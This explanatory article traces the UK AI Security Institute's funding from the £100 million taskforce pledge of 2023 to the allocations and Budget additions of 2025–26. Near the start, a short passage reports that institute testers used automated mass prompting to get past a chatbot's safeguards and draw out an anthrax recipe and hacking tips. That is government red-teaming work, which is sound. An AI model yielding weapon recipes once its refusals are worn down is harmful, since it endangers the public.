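# How the UK AI Security Institute has been funded since 2023, and how much it grants to outside researchers

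## What is the AI Security Institute, and how is its money counted?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, study their risks and possible remedies, and advise ministers and other governments. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and has since had four names and two homes. Quoted figures for its funding often differ because they measure different things.

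### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute's mission, according to its GOV.UK page, is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Testing is a large part of that. According to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff.

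*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) describes how four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot's safeguards blocked their direct requests, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts and eventually got a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes such findings to the developers, who try to fix the weakness.

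The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026), and that access can lapse. In September 2026 the institute wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a model from the American developer Anthropic. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

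The AI Security Institute researches both risks and remedies. The subjects it lists include how AI can assist cyber attacks, how strong developers' safeguards are, alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how people can oversee a system that does not). Its own staff and outside researchers funded by its grants share this work. The institute also gives away some of its testing software, notably the evaluation tool Inspect.

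Late in 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will also publish details of new international standards for the G20 governments to discuss.

### Its names and its place in government

- April 2023: the government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renames the Frontier AI Taskforce.
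- 2 November 2023: at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, within DSIT.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renames it the AI Security Institute.
- 21 July 2026: Burnham's new government announces that it will break up DSIT and move the institute to the centre of government.
- By October 2026: the institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

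Kyle slightly oversimplified the 2025 change when he presented it as one of name only. In his statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. But in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers had included "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks it would explore.

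Responsibility for the institute, at least, has now moved under the 2026 change. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Lords leader, Angela Smith, told Parliament the changes would apply from the day of the announcement "where possible". The institute's GOV.UK page now places it in the Cabinet Office. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced the renewal of the institute's partnership with its Canadian counterpart, in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*.

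Official descriptions of the destination vary. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) names the Cabinet Office, while its *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), published two days later, names the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two overlap, since the new Office brings together No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the Prime Minister. The new Office also contains a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which promotes the use of AI in public services and the economy and is separate from the 2023 taskforce.

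Sources disagree about whether the institute is part of a government department, which matters for how its money is counted. In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke reported that the institute would get £240 million "as it separates from the government to become an arm's length body" (*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, 2025). An arm's length body is a public organisation that a department funds and sponsors but does not run from day to day. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* coverage of the same £240 million called the institute "a DSIT directorate", meaning an ordinary part of the department.

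Civil Service World was right. Osborne Clarke was repeating a plan that the government did not carry out. In November 2024 Tech Monitor reported that a coming AI bill would make the institute independent of DSIT. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that Kyle told lawmakers the same the next month. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the junior minister Feryal Clark replied with general remarks on regulation and no commitment (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later DSIT named only two functionally independent parts of the department, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council. The institute then moved directly from one department to another.

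### From announcement to payment

Public money passes through several stages between a minister announcing it and a researcher receiving it, and each stage has its own figure. An invented grant programme shows how these figures differ. It runs for three financial years, each from 1 April to 31 March.

In May of year 1, a minister announces £10 million for outside research on AI safety. This is the announced sum, and such sums often cover several years and funders. Here, a technology company has promised £1 million of the total in computing credits. The company is a co-funder and the credits are in-kind support, so researchers will not receive that £1 million as cash.

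The department allocates the other £9 million: £2 million for year 1, £3 million for year 2 and £4 million for year 3. An allocation is authority to spend up to a set amount in a set period. For real departments, the process starts with a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets budgets for several years. The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. Parliament then approves the money each year in a Main Estimate, which a Supplementary Estimate revises later in the year. The department decides how much each of its units gets within those totals.

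The same money can appear in both an announcement and an allocation. The £240 million announced in June 2025 appears again in the research allocations that DSIT set out in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, so adding the two figures would count the institute's settlement twice.

In the invented programme, the applications take longer to assess than planned. The department realises it cannot spend £2 million by the end of March, so it moves £1 million into year 2 with the Treasury's agreement. This is officially called Budget Exchange, and it is common. For example, DSIT moved £180 million for EU programmes into later years in its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*.

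In February of year 1 the institute promises £3 million to a first group of universities, and in year 2 it promises £5 million to a second group. These promises to named recipients are called awards. The institute can award £3 million in a year with an allocation of £1 million without breaking its budget, because it pays the universities in instalments and most of these fall due later. These instalments, called payments, total £0.5 million in year 1, £3 million in year 2 and £3.5 million in year 3. The last £1 million falls due in a fourth year and will need its own budget.

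Outturn is what the programme actually cost the department each year. It differs from the payments for two reasons. First, the department pays a firm £0.3 million a year to handle the applications. This is a procurement contract, a purchase for the department's own use, not a grant. Second, government accounts record a cost in the year the work is done. The universities do £0.4 million of work in March of year 2 and are paid in April, so the sum counts towards outturn in year 2 and payments in year 3.

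| Invented programme, £ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10.0 | – | – | 10.0 |
| Allocated at first | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Allocated after revision | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Awarded | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Paid to recipients | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Outturn | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 7.9 |

All of these figures are true, but almost no two of them are comparable. In year 1, a journalist using the press release would value the programme at £10 million, while the universities would value it at £0.5 million. If a minister announces "£5 million for new projects" in year 2, the total is still £10 million, because the £5 million comes out of the original sum.

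The gap between allocation and outturn can be large. DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025).

### Where the figures come from

The accounts contain no such table for a unit like the institute. The law requires accounts from each department as a whole, and the directorates inside it don't publish their own. Arm's length bodies normally do. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, is one of these bodies, so the National Audit Office can report a separate total for it, which was £10.02 billion in 2024-25. If the government had carried out its 2024 plan, the institute would probably have had annual accounts too.

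The Estimates don't show the institute's budget separately. DSIT put its AI spending under one heading with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. For 2025-26 that heading came to £108.4 million of day-to-day spending and £238.3 million of capital spending. DSIT counts research and development as capital spending, so the day-to-day figure alone could leave out much of the institute's money.

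So the institute's finances have to come from several kinds of document, none of them complete:

- Departmental annual reports and accounts give audited outturn, mostly for the department and its large programmes. They also describe what smaller units did in the year.
- Treasury documents, such as Spending Reviews and Budgets, give allocations and new promises. The Estimates and their explanatory memoranda track how a department's allocations change during the year.
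- Ministers' written answers to MPs and peers can give a figure for the institute alone. Much depends on the wording of the question and on the minister's willingness to answer it, as Clark's reply on statutory powers illustrates.
- Spending transparency data are the monthly lists in which departments publish their payments above £25,000, with the name of the payee. They are good evidence of payment. They are weaker on grants that reach researchers through another body, since the first payee may be only the intermediary.
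- Freedom of information replies are answers to requests that any member of the public may make. A department normally has 20 working days to respond, and it can refuse on grounds such as cost or national security.

The break-up of DSIT will make this harder from 2026-27 onwards. A minister told peers that the institute has moved to the Cabinet Office, while UKRI, which helped to run some of its grants, is moving to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). Past figures may also change. When responsibility for government cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, DSIT restated its outturn for the previous year as if the move had already happened. If the Cabinet Office does the same for the institute, there will be two official versions of the same year's departmental spending,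 and a comparison will have to use only one of them.

The philanthropic funders of AI safety are foundations, donor-backed funds and wealthy individuals. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. These funders give mainly to universities, non-profit organisations and individual researchers. They usually publish the amounts they award, so their totals are more comparable with the "awarded" row of the table than with outturn.

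## What happened to the initial £100 million?

Ministers pledged the £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which they announced six months before they launched the institute. The money was for more than AI safety, and it almost certainly covered more than one financial year. DSIT's accounts for 2023-24 do not make clear how much of it the department spent in the first year, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that the institute "received £100 million".

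### The April 2023 announcement

The government announced the taskforce in March 2023 without a budget of its own. On 24 April, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised "£100 million in initial start-up funding". The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* (2023), gave no end date for the funding and no split between years. The word "initial" suggested that more money would follow, but did not commit the government to providing it.

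Safety was one of several aims. Ministers wanted the UK to have its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They also wanted hospitals, schools and businesses to use these models, and expected large productivity gains as a result. Safety and reliability mattered partly because people would not adopt systems they did not trust. Donelan went further and called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop.

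The taskforce was to invest the money "in foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The plan had little to do with safety research. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023), published the next day, reasonably presented the pledge as a bid for sovereignty and competitiveness.

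The £100 million was separate from about £900 million for computing, which the government had announced in the March Budget. The larger sum was for a new supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for researchers. The taskforce would help make sure the £900 million was well spent, but it did not hold that money, so its budget was not the combined £1 billion.

### How the purpose narrowed

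Within two months, the emphasis shifted towards safety. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) still gave the sum as "an initial £100 million", but safety research was now a key focus for the coming months, in time for the international summit that the UK would host that autumn. Hogarth's own statement was about AI safety, a field he considered short of resources, and did not mention public services.

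On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on the risks of the most advanced systems, but the older aims remained. Twelve days later, in a statement to MPs (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023), Donelan gave the taskforce three jobs: to build up safety research, strengthen UK capability in AI and find uses for frontier models in the public sector.

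According to the same statement, Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and the government had promised him the freedom to decide quickly, as the Vaccine Taskforce had done during the pandemic. But the civil servants on his team worked under a senior DSIT official, who reported to the department's permanent secretary. As accounting officer, the permanent secretary answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The taskforce's £100 million was therefore part of DSIT's budget rather than money in its own account.

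The taskforce's progress reports were mostly about safety. The first named nine outside partners, according to *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. They included ARC Evals and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy; and Trail of Bits, a computer security firm. By the second report, the taskforce had tripled its research team's capacity and added two more partners, Apollo Research and OpenMined (techUK, 2024).

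When the institute launched on 2 November, it took over the safety research and the testing of models. Markson (2023) reported the next day, in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, that the other two jobs, national capability and public services, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. Ministers had put those two jobs first in April.

Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, later acknowledged that the government had shifted towards safety after its AI white paper of March 2023, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He was answering a question from the chair of a House of Lords committee. He thought, however, that the white paper's tone had favoured innovation more than its content did. He said much of the government's effort had since gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit.

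The launch paper and the press release describe which tasks moved when the work was divided, but neither gives a breakdown of the £100 million between the institute and the teams that stayed behind.

### The promise for later years

DSIT's launch paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised to give the institute the same amount the taskforce had for 2024-25 every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. The funds would come from the government's research and development budget, which was due to reach £20 billion the following year.

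Other statements that day were vaguer. In its press release, the UK government said only that Sunak had committed to invest in AI safety until the end of the decade. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of the Lords communications and digital committee, Donelan (2023) described the institute's mission at length but did not mention money.

The promise is hard to value because it depended on the taskforce's funding for 2024-25, which DSIT did not publish. But it helps to settle how long the £100 million was meant to last. In November 2023 the taskforce already had money for the next financial year, so its funding covered more than one year.

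DSIT's budget papers also suggest that the pledge was still adding to the department's budget more than a year after the announcement of 24 April 2023. In its memorandum on the Main Estimate for 2024-25, DSIT (2024) listed the changes that ministers had made to its budget since the 2021 Spending Review, including transfers from other departments to support that announcement.

The £100 million probably covered 2023-24 and 2024-25. The plans from the 2021 Spending Review ended in March 2025, and ministers rarely fix a unit's budget beyond the end of a review period. A two-year sum would also explain why the launch paper used 2024-25 as the base for later years. But no minister said so in the April announcement or at the launch, and it may have covered a longer period.

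If the £100 million covered two years, a smaller amount in the taskforce's first year would have left more for the second, making the promise worth more. The table shows this with three invented splits of the £100 million. The last column assumes that the second year's amount continues for five more years, to March 2030.

| Invented split, £ million | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | Promised for 2025-26 to 2029-30 |
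|---|---|---|---|
| Most in the first year | 70 | 30 | 150 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Most in the second year | 30 | 70 | 350 |

An outsider in November 2023 could not have known which of these rows was closest to the truth. The promise also wasn't binding. Sunak's government lost office eight months later, and its successor decided the institute's funding after March 2025.

### What DSIT spent in 2023-24

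Some of the £100 million came from other departments' budgets, through transfers in the 2024-25 memorandum, so it did not add to the government's total budget. DSIT did not name the departments or say how much they contributed in total. It gave only one figure, a £6.5 million increase in their contributions to the institute under capital spending, compared with the previous year's final budget.

The performance report and financial review in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) present the institute as one of the department's achievements, but they do not give a separate figure for it or for the taskforce. This omission is not very surprising, since even the whole £100 million would have been less than 1% of the £13.1 billion DSIT spent that year.

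The budget heading that contained the institute, "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", is too broad to put a useful limit on what the taskforce could have spent. For 2023-24 it had £107.2 million of day-to-day funding and £144.0 million of capital, so spending of either £10 million or £90 million would be consistent with those totals.

The department's underspends are better evidence. DSIT finished 2023-24 with £244.5 million of its capital budget unspent, and it attributed £236.1 million of that to three programmes: a Met Office supercomputer, a scheme to diversify telecoms suppliers and a guarantee for researchers applying for EU grants. If the taskforce had held most of the £100 million in its final budget for the year and not spent it, DSIT would probably have listed that too. So the department seems either to have spent most of what it set aside for the taskforce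 or to have moved the rest to another year or programme beforehand. This isn't conclusive, because the £244.5 million is a net figure and overspending elsewhere could hide an underspend on the taskforce.

DSIT spent £27.7 million on the two-day AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The summit was closely tied to the taskforce, whose vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also the Prime Minister's representative for the event. But the requester asked only for the cost, and DSIT did not say which budget had paid it. If the money came out of the £100 million, the summit used more than a quarter of the pledge.

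Staff costs cannot account for much of the rest. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, DSIT told an MP that the Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers and planned to hire more. The taskforce's name suggests that the answer dates from autumn 2023. By May 2024 the technical team had passed 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. If 30 researchers each cost £200,000 for a full year, which is generous by civil service standards, the total would be £6 million. The actual figure for 2023-24 must have been lower, because most of them did not work there for the whole year. The civil servants who worked with them would add something to that.

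The taskforce and the institute also bought work from outside. A 2024 DSIT contract notice records the purchase, rather than grant funding, of "tool-enabled bio evals", which test what a model can do in biology when it has software tools. The purchase was for the institute. Some of the partners in the progress reports may have had similar contracts, although partners can also exchange advice or staff without a fee. Much of the computing power was to come from the AI Research Resource, which had its own budget.

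By February 2024, the institute was testing models before their release. It was also working with outside organisations on a set of tests for misuse, effects on society and the strength of safeguards, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). A team of that size could do this skilled work for far less than £100 million.

First-year spending could therefore have been anywhere from several million pounds, enough for the staff and a few contracts, to somewhat below £100 million, since part of the pledge was probably for 2024-25. Counting the summit raises the minimum to more than £30 million. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because the taskforce had no chair until June and only 14 researchers some months later. But one big purchase of computing time or of systems for public services could have pushed the total well above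 that.

### Did the institute "receive £100 million"?

The UK government has made this claim itself. In a reply to a Lords committee, it listed £100 million "in the AI Safety Institute" among the sums it had invested in AI over the previous decade. Five weeks before the institute's launch, Camrose (2023) had described the same money more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 28 September, telling peers that the government had announced £100 million in start-up funding for the taskforce. The later reply to the committee described the money as "invested" rather than "announced", and named the institute instead of the taskforce.

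When the institute opened, seven months of the 2023-24 financial year had passed, and the taskforce had been hiring, signing up partners and helping to prepare a summit. The institute can therefore have inherited only what was left of the £100 million. Some of that may have stayed with the DSIT teams that kept the work on public services and national capability. Whatever the institute did inherit was an allocation rather than money already invested.

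DSIT stated in the launch paper that, with the £100 million, the UK was providing more money for AI safety than any other country. That may have been true, since few governments had spent much on AI safety by 2023. But the £100 million was an announced total that probably covered two years, and two of the taskforce's three jobs were not safety work. The UK therefore spent less than £100 million on AI safety in 2023-24, though DSIT's published figures do not show how much less.

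The claim has some truth in it, because the institute grew directly out of the taskforce, with the same chair, advisory board and research team, and the pledged money paid for at least part of the institute's early work. It would be accurate to say that ministers promised £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. In a table of yearly spending, that sum belongs in the "announced" row for April 2023, and the figure for actual spending in 2023-24 has to stay blank.

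## How much has the institute been allocated, and how much has it spent, each year?

DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, but the Treasury's announcement gave no period for it. The institute's spending is unknown for every year so far because DSIT's accounts do not show its costs separately.

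The allocations come from three DSIT publications: its research budget for 2025-26 (April 2025), its plans up to 2029-30 (October 2025), and a memorandum on its Main Estimate for 2026-27 (May 2026), which compares the old and new budgets. The £120 million figure comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The best source for actual spending is DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which also has comparison figures for 2024-25.

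| Financial year | Announced, £ million | Allocation, £ million | Outturn, £ million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | Unknown share of the initial 100 | Unknown | Unknown | DSIT accounts (no separate figure) |
| 2025-26 | 66 | 66 at first, about 69 after revision | Unknown | DSIT, April 2025; DSIT, May 2026 |
| 2026-27 | 60 of the 240; share of the 120 unknown | 60 | Unknown (year not over) | DSIT, October 2025; DSIT, May 2026; HM Treasury |
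| 2027-28 | 60 of the 240; share of the 120 unknown | 60 | Not yet spent | DSIT, October 2025; HM Treasury |
| 2028-29 | 60 of the 240; share of the 120 unknown | 60 | Not yet spent | DSIT, October 2025; HM Treasury |
| 2029-30 | 60 of the 240; share of the 120 unknown | 60 | Not yet spent | DSIT, October 2025; HM Treasury |

The £66 million, £240 million and £120 million do not overlap, and together they come to £426 million of announced funding for 2025-26 onwards.

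### The £66 million covers one year

The AI Security Institute's allocation was £66 million for 2025-26, and DSIT allocated it £60 million for 2026-27. In June 2026, two months into the new financial year, the institute's website still listed "£66m in funding per financial year" among its resources, although that figure applied only to 2025-26.

The 2025-26 budget was a one-year budget that covered the gap between the 2021 Spending Review's plans and the 2025 review's plans, which began in April 2026. The Autumn Budget of 2024 set DSIT's funding for that year, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025). The settlement was £15.1 billion, including £13.9 billion for research and development (R&D), and the institute's £66 million came out of the R&D budget.

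DSIT called the £66 million "continued investment" but did not say how much the institute had received the year before, so it is impossible to tell whether the £66 million was a rise or a cut.

The institute's 2025-26 budget grew slightly during the year. According to DSIT, the £60 million for 2026-27 was £9.0 million, or 13.0%, less than the final budget for 2025-26, so that final budget must have been about £69 million, £3 million more than the original allocation. DSIT did not explain the increase. Other departments may have contributed, as they did in 2024-25, or DSIT may have moved money from elsewhere in its budget.

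The institute's website also mentions priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, through the AI Research Resource and the government's programme for a much larger supercomputer. The institute shares these machines with other researchers, so the sum is not income. DSIT put the money for the AI Research Resource in UKRI's budget for 2025-26, so any time the institute gets on those computers is probably additional to its £66 million.

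The £66 million may also leave out some staff costs. It is an R&D allocation, and the work of the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams might not count as research, so DSIT could be paying them from its administration budget. But the institute gives £66 million as its funding, so the amount left out is unlikely to be large.

### The £240 million was a small cut

The June 2025 Spending Review allocated £2 billion to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for computing, skills and wider use of AI. Civil Service World reported that the institute's £240 million was part of that £2 billion. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covered 2026-27 to 2029-30, and DSIT confirmed in October that the institute's share covered the same four years, at £60 million a year.

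The £240 million covers four years, because the institute's money is for R&D and so belongs to the capital budgets, which the Spending Review set for four years. That is £60 million a year, less than the £66 million it is compared with. Readers could easily mistake this for a rise to £80 million a year by dividing by three, since the same Civil Service World article reported £1.2 billion for digital projects "over the next three years".

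The £60 million average is £6 million, or 9%, below the £66 million for 2025-26. To keep the institute at £66 million a year for four years, the government would have needed £264 million.

There is no sign that the difference between the £66 million and the £60 million a year comes from how DSIT counted the money. The £240 million covers four full financial years, so no part-year lowers the average. DSIT also lists the £66 million and the four sums of £60 million in a single row of its R&D plans, so they are in the same budget category.

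DSIT has given little explanation for the fall. In May 2026 it wrote only that the institute's R&D spending had fallen "in line with the Spending Review settlement", without saying why the government had agreed a lower budget. A footnote to the October 2025 plans describes the funding as enough "to maintain current operations", so DSIT was not planning for the institute to grow. The footnote does not explain why the same operations would cost less than in 2025-26.

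One possible reason is that the budget for 2025-26 included one-off costs, such as equipment or a round of grants. Another is that the Treasury and DSIT settled on a round number without costing the institute's work in detail. The second seems plausible because the institute is the only organisation in DSIT's table with exactly the same amount in all four years.

A general squeeze on research can't be the reason, as most of DSIT's other R&D budgets were growing:

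| R&D allocation, £ million | 2025-26 | 2029-30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% |
| UK contribution to EU programmes | 2,736 | 2,200 | −20% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 720 | +8% |
| National Academies | 217 | 235 | +8% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 400 | +117% |
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | −9% |

Only the institute and the EU programmes have less money in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. DSIT gave reasons for the fall in EU spending, including the end of a temporary guarantee for researchers and an expected correction to what the UK pays.

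Until October 2026, DSIT planned to cut the institute's budget slightly in 2026-27, which was still the largest percentage cut of any R&D line it listed. Meanwhile, planned capital spending under the budget heading that includes AI rose by 89%, to £451.1 million. Most of the increase was for the AI Research Resource and for Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies.

The Sunak government promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024-25 level. The £60 million in the 2025 settlement was enough to keep that promise in cash terms only if the 2024-25 level was £60 million or less.

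These allocations are not guaranteed. DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money between years, reuse underspends and cut programmes that were not delivering. It included the £60 million for 2026-27 in the memorandum only because a House of Commons committee had asked for a breakdown of R&D, and it noted that the breakdown was not a firm spending commitment.

### The £120 million in the October 2026 Budget

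On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. The chancellor, John Healey, included it in a package of AI measures. HM Treasury said the money would help the institute test new systems, do research and develop technical standards.

Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the widely used programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also been involved in security incidents during tests. In its submission before the Budget, techUK had asked for more money for the institute, as it noted in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

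The £120 million equals two years of the institute's existing allocation and is more than the initial £100 million. It is small compared with the spending of the companies whose models the institute tests. CNA reported that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year. At CNA's exchange rate, £120 million is about $161 million, or just over 1% of Anthropic's expenses.

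The £120 million can't yet be converted into a yearly figure because the Treasury didn't say what period it covers. The Treasury did give a period for some other parts of the package, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for the AI Economics Institute. A report on the Budget document in the trade magazine Professional Security (2026) and techUK's summary also give no period for the £120 million.

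How the £120 million is spread over the years may depend on the type of money, because the Spending Review's day-to-day budgets end a year before its capital budgets. If it is for R&D, like the £240 million, the government could spread it over the three financial years from April 2027. If it is day-to-day money, the government may have to spend it in two. The table shows both cases, assuming equal amounts in each year and nothing extra in 2026-27.

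| £ million | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation before the Budget | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Assumption: R&D money over three years | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 360 |
| Assumption: day-to-day money over two years | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 360 |

The total is the same in both cases, 50% more than the Spending Review had provided, but the timing would affect how the institute could best use it. With £100 million a year until 2030, it could hire permanent staff. If its budget doubled for two years and then halved, it would have more reason to spend the extra money on equipment, contracts and short grants. Some of the money could arrive before April 2027, through a Supplementary Estimate.

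The rest of the package also included several sums that are easy to confuse with the institute's money:

- The National AI Biosecurity Initiative gets £165 million. Of this, £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The other £65 million is for surveillance of diseases and for medical countermeasures.
- The first phase of the National Cyber Shield gets £60 million to develop cyber defences that use AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with little supervision. This includes a £25 million challenge fund for British companies.
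- A National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre gets £70 million to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It will be part of the National Cyber Security Centre.
- The National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

techUK put the total for AI security at more than £415 million. That is the sum of the institute's £120 million and the first three items on the list, so £295 million of it is for other purposes. The £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit is not in techUK's total. Professional Security also mentions £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, but this may include the money for the Cyber Shield and the new centre, and adding it could count them twice.

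OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, as in-kind support for the biosecurity work. The credits do not add to the institute's budget, and the £200 million figure depends on the prices the companies set for their own products.

The package also includes extra money for Sovereign AI's scheme for buying research from companies. This could pay for work close to the institute's, since the Treasury listed AI security and assurance among the subjects the scheme will cover, along with health and care. The Treasury put the extra money at £60 million on 24 October, while techUK put it at £80 million in its summary after the Budget. Both gave £120 million as the institute's share.

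CNA put the whole package at around £600 million on 24 October, and techUK put it at more than £700 million after the Budget. The later total includes a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund that was not in the Treasury's first list. By either total, the institute received between a sixth and a fifth of the money.

### The allocations after inflation

Prices rise, so a budget that stays at £60 million buys less each year. The table converts the allocations into 2025-26 prices. It assumes inflation of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, and shows 3% as an alternative. The calculation divides each allocation by 1.02 (or 1.03) once for every year after 2025-26. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2027-28 is divided twice, which gives £57.7 million.

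| £ million | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation in cash | 66.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| In 2025-26 prices, 2% inflation | 66.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| In 2025-26 prices, 3% inflation | 66.0 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 53.3 |

The institute's budget for 2029-30 is 9% lower in cash terms than its original budget for 2025-26, and would be worth 16% less if inflation were 2% a year. DSIT's total R&D budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. The institute's costs could rise faster than general prices, because it competes with AI companies for staff.

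The Budget's extra £120 million more than reverses this. To keep the value of £66 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, the institute would need about £277 million at 2% inflation, £37 million more than the Spending Review gave it. If it gets all of the £120 million by March 2030, it will have roughly £80 million left for real growth.

### What the accounts show about spending

DSIT has published accounts for 2024-25 and 2025-26. The 2025-26 accounts include figures for both years, but the institute's actual spending is not in the sections most likely to show it: the financial review, the note on operating expenditure and the spending tables in Annex A.

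The financial review divides DSIT's spending into 12 areas. The most relevant combines digital policy, broadcasting, media and broadband. Spending in that area was £288.0 million in 2024-25 and £243.3 million in 2025-26. The note on operating expenditure sorts costs by type, such as consultancy, travel or grants. It describes a few of the department's own science grants individually, but the smallest is £101 million, far more than the institute could have given out.

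Annex A follows the headings that Parliament votes on. Capital outturn under the heading that covers AI, excluding arm's length bodies, was £181.4 million in 2024-25 and £122.1 million in 2025-26. This fall of a third is little guide to the institute's own spending, because much of it could be due to a large research programme on telecoms equipment that ended in March 2025, which DSIT describes under the same heading.

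The accounts do allow a rough estimate for 2025-26. DSIT spent £132.4 million less than its capital budget that year and gave reasons for most of the gap:

| Capital underspend in 2025-26 | £ million |
|---|---|
| UKRI | 43.0 |
| AI Group, because of a supercomputer project | 21.3 |
| Building Digital UK, which pays for broadband | 19.1 |
| British Technology Investments, gain on a sale | 15.9 |
| British Technology Investments, financial transactions | 5.1 |
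| No reason given | 28.0 |
| Total | 132.4 |

Any underspend by the institute is probably part of the remaining £28.0 million that is unexplained. If so, the institute spent at least £41 million of its final budget of about £69 million, and likely more, since it is unlikely to be responsible for the whole unexplained amount. But the £132.4 million is a net figure, like the underspend for 2023-24, so this estimate is too weak to include in the outturn column.

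The same method does not work for 2024-25, because the institute's budget for that year is unknown and the department's total underspend was many times larger than any budget the institute could have had.

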